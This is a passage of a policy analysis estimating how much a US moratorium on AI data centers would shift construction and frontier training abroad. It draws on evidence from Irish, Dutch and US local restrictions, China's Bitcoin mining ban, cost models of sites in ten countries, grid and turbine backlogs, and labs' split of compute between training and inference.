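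Irish data centers used more electricity every year while the restriction was in force. They accounted for 5 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2015, 18 percent in 2022 and 23 percent in 2025, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office and news reports on its figures. They used about 5,300 gigawatt-hours in 2022, based on their 18 percent share of the 29,500 gigawatt-hour national total given in Echo Live's *Data centres increased electricity consumption by 30% in 2022*. In 2025 their consumption rose by 10 percent to 7,663 gigawatt-hours, according to IrishCentral. Their average demand therefore grew by about 270 megawatts in three years under the restriction.

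The statisticians attributed the rise in 2022 to existing data centers using more electricity and to new ones joining the grid. The new ones presumably had connection agreements that predated the regulator's direction. A company with such an agreement had no reason to go abroad and could keep adding servers to its halls for years. The Moratorium Act would leave less room for such growth because it would also stop half-built projects.

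Ireland replaced its restriction with a set of conditions. Energy Connects' *Ireland Ends Moratorium on New Power Links to Data Centers* reports that a new data center must install generators or batteries able to meet its full demand, and must supply power to the national grid when asked. Larger sites must also arrange new renewable generation equal to at least 80 percent of their annual use, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026). Developers who can afford this can now build in Dublin, so such conditions should push fewer projects abroad than a ban would. They also make Ireland more expensive for developers leaving the United States.

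The Netherlands restricted data centers by location and size. In 2019 Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving new data centers for about a year. In February 2022 the national government barred new data centers larger than 10 hectares with a connection of 70 megawatts or more for nine months, and it later made the rule permanent. It exempted two areas in the north, Eemshaven and Hollands Kroon, which already had hyperscale campuses. Meta gave up its plan for a very large campus at Zeewolde in 2022, after national politicians turned against it.

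It is hard to say where the blocked Irish and Dutch projects went. Johor had almost no data centers before Singapore's pause, so a jump there was easy to see. A developer turned away from Dublin or Amsterdam could choose among Frankfurt, Madrid, Milan and several Nordic cities, where data center construction was already growing and a few extra projects would not stand out. The capacity totals are therefore consistent with almost any leakage rate. The Dutch exemptions probably reduced leakage somewhat, since companies could still build very large data centers in the Netherlands.

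### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin miners are computers that compete to guess a number. The winner adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public record and receives new coins as payment. The miners' combined computing power, or hashrate, is the number of guesses they make per second. Mining uses a lot of electricity and almost no data, so miners can operate wherever power is cheap.

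On May 21, 2021, a committee of China's cabinet, the State Council, promised to crack down on Bitcoin mining. Within a month, officials in Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Yunnan and Sichuan, which had about 90 percent of Chinese mining, had ordered miners to shut down. Some also told power companies to cut miners off. The ban was stricter than the Moratorium Act because it covered existing operations as well as new ones.

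After China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, the world's hashrate, the number of guesses miners' computers make per second, fell sharply. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts the low point at 57 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second on June 27. The hashrate was back to 194 by December 21, almost its level before the ban, and reached a record 248 in February 2022.

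Bitcoin's own rules partly explain this fast recovery. The software adjusts the difficulty of the guessing so that somebody wins about every ten minutes, however many machines are competing. *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* (de Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues, 2022) reports that the hashrate in early July was 45 percent lower than in May. The remaining miners were sharing the same payout, so once the software had adjusted, each machine earned about 80 percent more coins. Anyone outside China with spare electricity had a strong reason to plug in more machines. A shortage of AI compute would similarly raise what foreign data centers could charge.

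The United States gained the most, with its share of world mining rising from 11 percent in January 2021 to 22 percent in June, 35 percent in August and 38 percent in January 2022. Some of that growth would have happened without the restrictions. American miners had already increased their computing power by two-thirds in the first half of 2021, and Cambridge Judge Business School found that China's share had fallen from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021, before the restrictions began.

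Kazakhstan, which borders Xinjiang, had 18 percent of the world's Bitcoin mining by August 2021, and its hashrate peaked in October. The country then had repeated blackouts and, in January 2022, a week-long internet shutdown. The government also raised taxes on miners and cracked down on unregistered ones. By January, Kazakhstan's share had fallen to 13 percent.

The Cambridge figures show no mining in China in July and August 2021, then 22 percent of the world total in September. Miners could hardly have built new sites on that scale in a month. The Cambridge researchers think that many had kept mining in secret, using small sites and off-grid electricity, and had hidden their location behind foreign internet addresses until they felt safe. Disguised locations also seem to explain why the data show mining in Germany and Ireland, where the researchers know of no significant operations.

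The data also cover only part of the market. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance gets them from a few mining pools, groups of miners who share their earnings, and these have covered between 32 and 38 percent of the world's hashrate. The total hashrate doesn't depend on where miners claim to be, so it provides a check on these figures. The pool data put 44 percent of mining in China just before the ban, and the total hashrate then fell by 45 percent. So most Chinese miners probably did switch off in June, and many of them came back.

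*The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) measured electricity use and found a leakage rate of 31 percent, much lower than the complete leakage that the recovery of the world's hashrate suggests. The paper compared the four Chinese mining provinces with other provinces, and the five main American mining states with other states, before and after May 2021. Relative to the places without much mining, consumption fell by 1,692 gigawatt-hours a month in each Chinese mining province and rose by 419 in each American mining state. The leakage rate is the total American rise of 2,095 divided by the total Chinese fall of 6,768. For electricity generated from fossil fuels, the rate was 37 percent.

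Customs records also show that after the ban, China's exports of mining equipment to the main mining countries rose 30 percent compared with exports of similar electronics, and most of the increase went to the United States. American imports of mining machines rose 58 percent in the same kind of comparison, and the effect peaked several months after the ban.

The two results are compatible. The world's hashrate would probably have kept rising without the ban, so even though it was back to its old level by December, there was still less mining than there would have been. Newer machines also make more guesses with the same electricity, so computing power can recover before electricity use does. Some of the remaining gap may be mining that moved to other countries, because the 31 percent counts only the United States. The economists found no statistically significant rise in electricity use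 in the other main mining countries, but national totals may be too coarse to show one.

The 31 percent figure could also be too high, because Texas and Georgia were attracting factories and ordinary data centers in the same two years. The economists controlled for weather, pandemic restrictions and local economic activity, measured by brightness at night, but those controls may not have removed all the effects of that growth. Even so, this is the best measurement of leakage in any computing industry, and it comes from an industry that is unusually easy to move.

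Researchers disagree about what the move did to emissions. De Vries and colleagues combined the Cambridge map with each place's electricity mix and estimated that renewable sources supplied 41.6 percent of Bitcoin's electricity on average in 2020 and 25.1 percent in August 2021. They estimated that the carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour rose by 17 percent, from 478 grams to 558. Miners had lost access to hydropower in Sichuan and Yunnan, where many used to spend the rainy season, and had switched to gas power in the United States and old, inefficient coal plants in Kazakhstan.

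That method assumes miners use the average electricity mix of their local grid. George and colleagues instead looked at which power stations produced less when the miners left. In China, these were fossil-fuel plants, even in Yunnan, which gets more than 80 percent of its electricity from renewables. Yunnan's dams kept running and sold their power to other provinces. In the American mining states, the extra electricity came mainly from old coal plants, which ran for 1.8 more hours a day. This evidence suggests that fossil-fuel plants had supplied the additional electricity needed for mining in both countries. Because less mining arrived in America than left China, the ban still cut the two countries' combined fossil-fuel generation by about 3,550 gigawatt-hours a month.

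### Local bans in the United States

Moving to the next town is far easier than moving abroad, so a town's restrictions should often push data centers to nearby towns. One example is Project Blue, a data center planned for Tucson, Arizona. In August 2025, the city council voted unanimously not to annex its site. By the end of the month, the developer, Beale, had applied to build it just outside the city limits instead, according to AZ Luminaria (2025), a local news site. In December, the project was close to final approval from the surrounding county, and Beale planned to break ground in January and open in 2027, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025).

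Other developers challenge restrictions in court instead of moving. Hill County, Texas, passed a one-year moratorium in May 2026. A developer sued, arguing that the county had exceeded its legal authority, and officials rescinded the moratorium within weeks, as Lee reported in *Texas county lifts data center ban after lawsuit* (2026). A lawsuit would be less likely to succeed against an act of Congress, because counties have only the powers that their state gives them.

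The best-known case is from Memphis, where a data center project by Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, met opposition. *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, says the project then "was moved across the state line" to Mississippi, where it affects people who breathe the same air and drink the same water.

The details only partly support this argument. Memphis had no moratorium when xAI chose its site in Southaven, a Memphis suburb in Mississippi. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* reports that the city council gave a temporary pause its initial approval only in August 2026. The company's two Memphis data centers kept operating, and in late July Musk announced another one there. When the Mississippi governor's office unveiled the Southaven project, Musk described it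 as "our third massive data center in the greater Memphis area".

xAI does appear to have moved its power supply across the state line, from Memphis to Southaven, Mississippi. It ran its first Memphis data center partly on temporary gas turbines. An environmental law group counted 35 when the company had applied for a permit for 15, and threatened to sue. The county approved the 15, and according to one of the group's attorneys, dozens of temporary turbines disappeared around the time similar machines began to appear in Southaven. Mississippi let portable turbines run for up to a year without air permits. By July 2026, state regulators had counted 69 at the Southaven site, which supplied a data center on the Memphis side of the line. A company can evidently keep its computers in one jurisdiction and put the pollution in another with looser rules.

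*Bans and Moratoriums* warns that a town's moratorium may push data centers into a neighboring area with weaker protections. It says a state can deal with this better than a town can, but faces the same problem with its own neighbors. It calls this a collective action problem. A town that refuses a data center gives up the tax revenue and may still pay higher electricity bills if the project goes ahead elsewhere on the same grid.

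In September 2025, Prince George's County, Maryland, paused new data centers for six months. A participant in the debate there told Spotlight PA (2026) that residents were already paying more for electricity because of data centers in Virginia, and wanted national rules because "the grid doesn't know what jurisdiction you're in". David Lapp, Maryland's official advocate for household electricity customers, saw county moratoriums as a way to buy time while the state fills gaps in its consumer protections.

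Supporters of a national ban therefore agree with its opponents that restrictions push construction elsewhere, but they see this as a reason to act at a higher level. By the same reasoning, if a county ban fails because developers go to the next county, a national ban could fail because they go to another country. For harms that cross borders, the remedy would then be an international agreement.

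New York's pause will be a useful test of whether state restrictions push data centers into other states. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, predicts that investment will "flow elsewhere", according to Fox Business' *New York becomes first state to freeze new AI data centers*. There should soon be many other cases to study. Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, cites a count of at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents or local rules blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. Tracking those projects for two years could show where the developers went.

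### How close these cases come to frontier training

Bitcoin mining recovered in six months because it is about as portable as heavy computing can be. Miners often install their machines in containers that can be moved by truck. George and colleagues note that AI data centers are less mobile in the short term because they put more money into fixed equipment, such as advanced cooling and fiber-optic connections. Mining machines also crossed borders freely, whereas companies need an American export license to send the most advanced AI chips to many countries, and the Moratorium Act's export ban would go further. For both reasons, the 31 percent for mining is likely to be higher than the figure for frontier training would be in the first year or two.

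AI chips are also more flexible than Bitcoin machines in that they can do many kinds of work. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, relied on miners with graphics processors, the family of chips that AI developers also use. On September 15, 2022, its software stopped using mining. Almost at once, the computing power devoted to other currencies that the same chips could mine rose by about 30 percent of what Ethereum had been using. George and colleagues call this a rough figure because the currencies use different kinds of puzzle. Bitcoin's specialized machines had no comparable alternative use. If Congress stopped construction only at sites that met its definition of an AI data center, some of the chips meant for them would probably end up in smaller American data centers outside that definition.

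Data centers in cities like Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam also differ from frontier training because companies build them there largely to be near users and other companies' networks. A delay of even a fraction of a second matters when someone is waiting for a reply, so the projects that Singapore turned away went to nearby Johor and Batam and not to, say, Norway. Nobody is waiting during a training run, so a developer can consider any country with enough electricity, and frontier training would have far more possible hosts than Singapore's data centers did.

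But very few of them have enough electricity. Johor, in Malaysia, is the biggest success story of data center leakage, yet five years after Singapore's pause began, all of Malaysia's data centers together were using 434.5 megawatts. The turbines that SpaceXAI had installed in Southaven by July 2026 to power one data center could produce about 1,775 megawatts, roughly four times as much.

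## How fast could the same capacity be built abroad?

A national ban in the United States would stop many gigawatts of data center construction. Foreign builders would replace that capacity only if data centers still made money abroad and they could find enough electricity. A financial model published in June 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, suggests that companies would lose little by building abroad, but that many would wait years for power.

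### The same data center in ten countries

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimated what the same data center would be worth in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. The data center draws 100 megawatts, runs Nvidia's Blackwell chips and belongs to a hyperscaler that pays for it out of profits.

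For each country, they estimated the cost of the building, chips, cooling and generators, and the yearly bills for electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes. They subtracted these costs from twelve years of income plus what the business would be worth after that. They assumed that a GB200, an Nvidia unit containing two AI chips, would at first rent for $10 an hour, that customers would use it 70 percent of the time, and that the owner would replace the chips every four years. They discounted later income by about 6 percent a year, which is roughly what it costs a large technology company to raise money, after inflation. They call the result the life cycle value, and it is about $10 billion for the American site.

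A data center's opening date depends on its power supply, so the analysis has two versions. In one, the owner waits for a grid connection. In the other, the owner starts with gas turbines or engines on the site (behind-the-meter power) and connects to the grid later. The main results average the two.

Opening the American site a year late would cost $543 million, about 5.5 percent of the site's value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less, $441 million, because electricity takes up less than 5 percent of the site's revenue. Losing typical state tax breaks would cost $338 million. Chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80 percent of the upfront cost and sell for similar prices everywhere, so India's cheap construction labor doesn't save its builders much.

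The estimated cost of delay comes almost entirely from the 6 percent discount rate. A payment of $10 billion that arrives one year late is worth 10 ÷ 1.06, or $9.43 billion, a loss of about $570 million. The $543 million estimate therefore leaves out what OpenAI or Google might lose if a rival used the extra year to train a better model and win over their customers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think this effect is important, but they calculated revenue from chip rental prices, which don't capture it. For companies like these, a year's delay probably costs more than 5.5 percent.

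The UAE ranked first, with a value 3.5 percent above that of the United States, which ranked second. Germany ranked last. One more year of delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

### What a company would lose by going abroad

Phillips-Robins and colleagues oppose the Moratorium Act, which they think would give authoritarian countries an advantage. They did not model a ban, but their ranking shows roughly what a blocked company would give up by building abroad. A one-year delay cuts the value of the American site by 5.5 percent, which puts it below Finland, Canada and India. A site in any of those three countries is therefore worth at most about 5.5 percent less than an American site that opens on time. At least one other country is within 8 percent, because the UAE ranked sixth in a scenario where a long war left it 7.8 percent behind the United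 States.

A company that could not build at home would compare these losses with the cost of waiting. At a 6 percent annual discount rate, waiting one year costs about 6 percent of the site's value, two years 11 percent and three years 16 percent. A company that expected the ban to last much more than a year would be better off building in Finland or Canada, if it could get a site there. The Moratorium Act has no end date, so few companies would plan on a short wait.

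A ban would raise the price of compute, which would also raise profits abroad. In the model, 5 percent more revenue raises a data center's value by about 8.5 percent. A lasting price increase of a little over 3 percent would therefore offset a 5.5 percent disadvantage, even without a fall in chip prices.

The weakest assumption is that a data center earns the same revenue in every country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared what Google and Amazon charge to rent an older generation of chips. Prices in most countries were within 10 percent of each other, but prices in South Korea were 23 percent higher. A 10 percent difference in revenue would change a site's value by about 17 percent, three times the effect of a year's delay, so the ranking of countries could easily be wrong. But a foreign site worth 17 percent less than the American one would still be worth more than $8 billion. Under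 a ban, companies that didn't build abroad would have to wait or build nothing, so they would have good reason to go abroad even if the ranking is wrong.

### How much foreign builders would have to replace

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance in its dataset and China had 15 percent. Suppose the United States also accounts for 75 of every 100 units of compute that companies add each year. Other countries would then have to quadruple their additions, from 25 units to 100, to replace everything a ban stopped. If they doubled their additions, they would replace a third of it.

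Newer data change these numbers somewhat. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. These shares largely reflect recent additions, because the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that pace, about 60 percent of all the computing power sold so far was sold in the past year.

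The most useful breakdown of future additions is Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI. It projects that the world's AI capacity will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031. The United States would then have a little under 70 percent, China 15 percent, Europe about 5 percent and other countries 11 percent. Because the total grows more than tenfold, the capacity companies add would be split in roughly the same shares.

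China would probably replace little of the lost American capacity. American export controls restrict its access to the best chips, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, a leading Chinese chipmaker, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say China already has enough land and power for every chip it could plausibly make. Most of the replacement would therefore have to come from other countries, which makes the job harder:

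| Source of the shares | US | China | Other countries | Increase other countries need to replace all US additions | US additions replaced if other countries double theirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025 | 75 | 15 | 10 | 8.5 times | 13% |
| Epoch AI, chips since 2022 | 72 | 10 | 18 | 5 times | 25% |
| Europe 2031, forecast for 2031 | 69 | 15 | 16 | 5.3 times | 23% |

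According to the two more recent sets of figures, countries other than China would have to add about five times as much capacity as planned to replace what the US would have built. If the ban led them to double their planned additions, the leakage rate would be about 25 percent.

A fivefold increase is more plausible than it sounds, because the computing power of new chips already grows 2.5-fold a year, or fivefold in about 21 months. If foreign construction follows that trend, builders would have to reach immediately a pace they would otherwise reach almost two years later. Electricity would be harder to scale up than chips, since part of the growth in computing power comes from chips that do more work per watt.

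Globaia (2026), which republished Epoch AI's data on 86 large AI data centers, shows their combined capacity rising from 13.3 gigawatts in September 2026 to 31.4 gigawatts in January 2028. If 72 percent of that increase is American, a ban would have stopped about 13 gigawatts over those 16 months, more than New York City's peak demand, which Epoch AI puts at 11 gigawatts. The true figure would be higher, because the 86 sites hold only an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute (*Epoch AI's AI data centers*).

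Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts of data center projects already announced in six countries: 5 each in the UAE and India, 4 in South Korea, 3.6 in Canada, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia and 2.5 in Brazil. It forecasts that European capacity will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 by 2031. Developers planned these projects without a ban, so any replacement for American capacity would have to be built in addition to them and would compete for the same grids.

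Data center growth could be much slower than in the Europe 2031 forecast. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that electricity use by all data centers will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. That increase equals about 53 gigawatts of continuous power use. If growth is slower everywhere, foreign builders would have fewer gigawatts to replace, but they would still need to multiply their own plans by about the same factor.

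### How long a foreign site takes

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that time to power, the time from a project's approval to its first running chips, is 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. They estimate two to three years for most of the other countries.

The estimate for the United States is the best supported. Among 20 large projects in Epoch AI's data, sites that ran mainly on their own power took an average of 13 months to open their first phase, and sites that relied on the grid took 25. Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised these figures to 18 and 30 months, which average 24, because the data probably overrepresent unusually fast projects and grid queues have since grown. For other countries, they had data on far fewer projects, and they describe their confidence as moderate to low. Their estimate of 39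 months for a grid-connected site in India is based mainly on two projects by one company, Colt.

These figures count from when a project has its permits, so they leave out the time needed to find a site and get approval. They also stop at the first chips, and in the model, bringing the full 100 megawatts into use takes another year. A company with an approved British site would therefore need nearly four years to finish it. Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a 100-megawatt data center there. Specialist developers sell sites that already have permits, which would help the first American companies to arrive, but only until those sites ran out.

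Even in the UAE, the fastest country to build in, a project approved on the day a ban took effect would take almost two years to run its first chips. Until then, the extra foreign capacity would have to come from expanding or speeding up existing projects, or from data centers with spare power. Malaysia has some spare power, since in mid-2025 its operators were using less than half the electricity they had declared.

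The model also estimates the wait for one more site in each country. If a ban sent dozens of developers to Finland at once, they would compete for the same substations and each would wait longer. Many countries already have long queues for grid connections. Phillips-Robins and colleagues collected these reported waits for new data centers, mostly from the IEA:

| Place | Reported wait for a grid connection |
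|---|---|
| Netherlands | up to 10 years |
| Germany | up to 7 years |
| United Kingdom | 5–7 years |
| Kanto region, Japan | more than 5 years |
| Spain | 3–5 years |
| Malaysia and Italy | under 3 years |
| Queensland, Australia | more than 2 years |
| United States | 1–3 years (up to 7 in Northern Virginia) |

The model's times are shorter because half of each estimate assumes that the owner starts with on-site power.

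A grid connection often needs new power lines as well as a place in the queue. In India, a typical line between states takes 30 to 36 months to build, not counting delays from land disputes. In South Korea, more than half of recent grid upgrades have run late, and one line to the capital region is eight years behind schedule. The UAE avoids much of this delay because officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first.

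Some of these queues are shorter than they look. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data center requests disappear when grid operators ask developers to pay. Governments could clear these requests fairly quickly. They could also connect data centers that agree to use less power when the grid is under strain. The IEA estimates that the United States and the European Union could fit in about 110 gigawatts of new data centers if those sites cut their demand 1 percent of the time. A foreign government that wanted displaced American projects badly enough could use both measures.

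### Gas turbines and transformers

Developers who can't get a grid connection usually turn to gas. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that on-site power can let a data center open a year or more sooner. But the IEA calculates that a data center needs gas capacity 30 to 70 percent above its demand to run reliably, and it cautions that on-site power may not be faster at large scale because turbines are so scarce. The IEA's view seems to fit a ban better, because many developers would be looking for turbines at once.

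Buyers wait years for large gas turbines. GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, had a backlog of 116 gigawatts in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to Martucci (2026) in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. In August, Penrod (2026) reported in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* that Siemens Energy's backlog was close to 70 gigawatts, with waits of three years or more. Smaller turbines arrive sooner but are also getting scarcer. Buyers of large transformers, which step voltage up or down between power lines and users, wait more than two years on average in North America and sometimes as long as five.

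A ban would free some of this equipment, because American data centers are among the buyers. Almost all on-site power projects for data centers are American. Developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of them, but only 5.6 gigawatts are under construction, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a summary of the IEA's findings by the newsletter currentclimatedp. With the IEA's 30 to 70 percent spare capacity, 5.6 gigawatts of turbines and engines could supply about 3.3 to 4.3 gigawatts of data centers. That would help foreign builders significantly, but it is small next to the 13 gigawatts or more that a ban would have stopped by early 2028.

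Moving the equipment abroad would not be simple either. A large gas turbine turns at a speed matched to the local grid. American, Canadian, South Korean, Saudi and Brazilian grids run at 60 cycles a second, while grids in Europe, India, the UAE and Australia run at 50, so a large turbine built for Texas would work in Alberta but not in Finland. Smaller turbines adapt more easily because many drive their generators through gears. Manufacturers build large transformers to order for a particular site, so a canceled American order would often free a place in a factory's schedule rather than a transformer that could be used elsewhere.

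Other customers would also want the freed places in the turbine queue. Siemens Energy executives said in November that demand was coming from many industries and could stay high through 2035 (Penrod 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). American utilities are among the likely buyers, since a ban on data centers would not stop them from replacing old power plants. A foreign data center might get its turbine a year or two sooner, but probably not within the first year.

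GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power are expanding turbine production, and the Italian company Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). Siemens Energy also plans to increase its transformer capacity by 50 percent by 2030. Much of this capacity would arrive too late to help in the first years of a ban that started in 2027.

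AI chips would be the easiest equipment to redirect. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank in Washington, writes that American AI companies "can't get enough of them", and the IEA expects a shortage of the memory used in these chips to last at least through 2027. If the US government allowed their export, the operator of any foreign site with power would want the chips that American sites could no longer use.

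### What foreign sites could add in four years

These waits allow a rough estimate of leakage, assuming that foreign builders add almost nothing extra in the first two years of a ban and that countries other than China then double their additions in the third and fourth years. If the world would otherwise have added the same amount each year, the leakage rate over the four years would be about 13 percent. If additions would otherwise have grown by half each year, it would be about 17 percent, because the later years would count for more. If those countries tripled their additions instead of doubling them, the two rates would be 25 and 35 percent.

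Leakage could be higher if companies prepared for a ban before it started. Congress would debate the bill for months, and hyperscalers could use that time to buy foreign sites and reserve grid connections. Leakage could be lower if foreign projects were already using most of the available power, because doubling would then not be feasible.

The estimate is less reliable for places outside the model's ten countries. The model leaves out all of Latin America. It also leaves out Saudi Arabia, where developers have announced 3.5 gigawatts, and Norway and Malaysia, where companies already run large AI sites.

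The model's 100-megawatt data center is also far smaller than the sites where companies train their best AI models. The largest AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1,246 megawatts for its computing equipment alone, according to Epoch AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that most costs rise in proportion to size, so their financial results should also hold for a one-gigawatt site. The waiting times may not hold, because a country that can supply 100 megawatts at each of ten substations may not be able to supply a gigawatt at any one of them. A 720-megawatt data center planned in Northumberland, in northern England, should open in 2030 and reach full size in 2036.

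## Would frontier training move, or mainly the serving of users?

During the first year or two of a ban, American AI companies would probably move far more inference abroad than training. Training can take place almost anywhere with enough power, but a company can expand it without moving it. If the company rents foreign chips to serve its users, it can switch its American chips to training.

### What each kind of work needs

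The Brookings think tank's *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) gives the usual reason to expect training to leave first. Training depends far less on location than serving users does, because serving users is sensitive to delays in replying. A company could train a model in Finland, copy it to the United States and serve Americans from the data centers it already has there.

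For most uses, though, serving American users from abroad would add only a small delay. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second. Helsinki is about 6,600 kilometers from New York, so a signal needs at least 66 milliseconds to get there and back, and perhaps a tenth of a second over real cables. People who already wait several seconds for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice the delay, but it would matter more in a live voice conversation. Some customers, such as government agencies, may insist that their data stay in the country. Much other inference could move, and for users in Europe or Asia a foreign data center may be closer than an American one.

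Training is harder to move than the latency argument suggests. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so slow links between them leave them idle. The simplest solution is to put them all at one very large site, and the largest sites are in the United States. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A foreign site would have to be enormous to replace the largest American one, and larger still a year later.

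Staff are a weaker reason for training to stay in the US, because researchers can start and monitor a run from an office in San Francisco. But technicians have to be on site to replace failed chips and cables, and a new foreign site would need time to hire them.

Secrecy matters more. A training site holds the company's code, its training data and an unreleased model. Brookings points out that a host government, even a close ally, may have the legal power to make a company disclose data or change its operations. Serving users abroad also exposes a copy of the model weights to some risk of theft, but a company could keep to models it has already released. Brookings considers inference for research about as sensitive as training.

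### Expanding training without moving it

Suppose a frontier AI lab has 100 units of compute in the United States and uses 30 for training and 70 for other work, mostly inference. A ban stops it from building more at home, so it rents 40 units abroad and moves 40 units of inference there. That frees 40 American units for training, which grows from 30 to 70 units, all still in the United States.

In this example, the leakage rate for frontier training is zero because no training takes place abroad, yet the lab trains more than twice as much as before. Suppose that without the ban it would have doubled its American compute and kept the same split, with 60 units for training and 140 for other work. Compared with that outcome, the ban has increased the lab's training and halved its other work. Someone who supports a ban to slow frontier AI would therefore learn little about whether it worked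 by counting the training runs that moved overseas.

Construction leakage could also be zero, because the 40 foreign units might be in data centers that developers would have built anyway, with the lab outbidding their other customers.

Serving fewer users would leave a lab with less money for training, because users' payments fund it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. A lab that gave up half of its inference would lose much of its income, although a shortage of compute would let it charge more for the rest.

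Labs can already move work in this way. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building software that assigns tasks to different kinds of chips at different cloud companies. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated network that connects its Fairwater AI data centers so that the company can shift their capacity between training and other jobs.

### How much American compute labs could free

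Labs could also take over chips that other American companies now use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five labs with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, openly available models, and systems that choose social media posts and ads.

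AI companies sometimes rent chips from one another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

Epoch AI measures compute in equivalents of the H100, an older Nvidia AI chip. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the five labs in December 2025 that add up to about 6.1 million, out of roughly 16 million running worldwide. If 72 percent of the world total was in the United States, as customs records suggest, the country had about 11.5 million. Even if the five labs kept all their chips there, other users had about 5.4 million. By outbidding all of those users, the labs could have increased their American compute by almost 90 percent.

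Finding room abroad for inference would be harder. If all five labs did what the lab in the example did, they would need about 2.4 million H100 equivalents in other countries. Based on the same customs data, only about 2.9 million were running outside the United States and China. The labs could not have rented most of those at once, but finding enough would get easier as foreign capacity grew.

Labs' actual compute split differs from the 30 and 70 in the example. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between inference and R&D, which includes training, and the R&D share was larger in 2024. According to Epoch AI, which relied on press reports, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference.

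The final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for only a small part of an AI company's R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at about 10 percent for OpenAI in 2024 ($500 million out of $5 billion), and at 12 percent and 23 percent for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models the companies never released.

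If the 10 percent figure for OpenAI still held in 2025, final runs took about 5 percent of all its compute that year. A lab could then move most of its work abroad and still have enough American chips for its final runs, provided enough of those chips were at one site or well connected. Experiments would be harder to keep in the United States because they use far more compute.

Inference is probably taking a growing share of AI computing, though researchers disagree about how much. Brookings cites the IEA, which says that AI's energy use has already "shifted decisively from training to inference", and McKinsey, which expects inference to overtake training in 2027. An August 2025 report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute found no clear trend, because labs might respond to higher demand by training larger models. The more inference a lab runs, the more work it could move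 abroad to free American chips for training.

### Linking distant sites

Many of the freed chips would be scattered across the country, so it matters how well labs can train a single model across several sites. Labs have done this for some time. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra, its top model at the end of 2023, across several data centers.

Microsoft has since linked data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart, by high-speed fiber, according to GeekWire. Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft general manager, said in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that a network of sites supports a single training job. It isn't clear how closely work at the sites is coordinated. Splitting one calculation across 700 miles is difficult, but giving each site a different part of the job is much easier.

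Labs can separate many parts of modern training. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, is the part that needs constant communication between chips. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Each attempt is inference and needs only a few chips. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* notes that reinforcement learning and the generation of training data are easier to spread out than pre-training. Under a ban, a lab could pre-train a model in Wisconsin and run its practice attempts in Norway, if it were willing to keep an unreleased model there.

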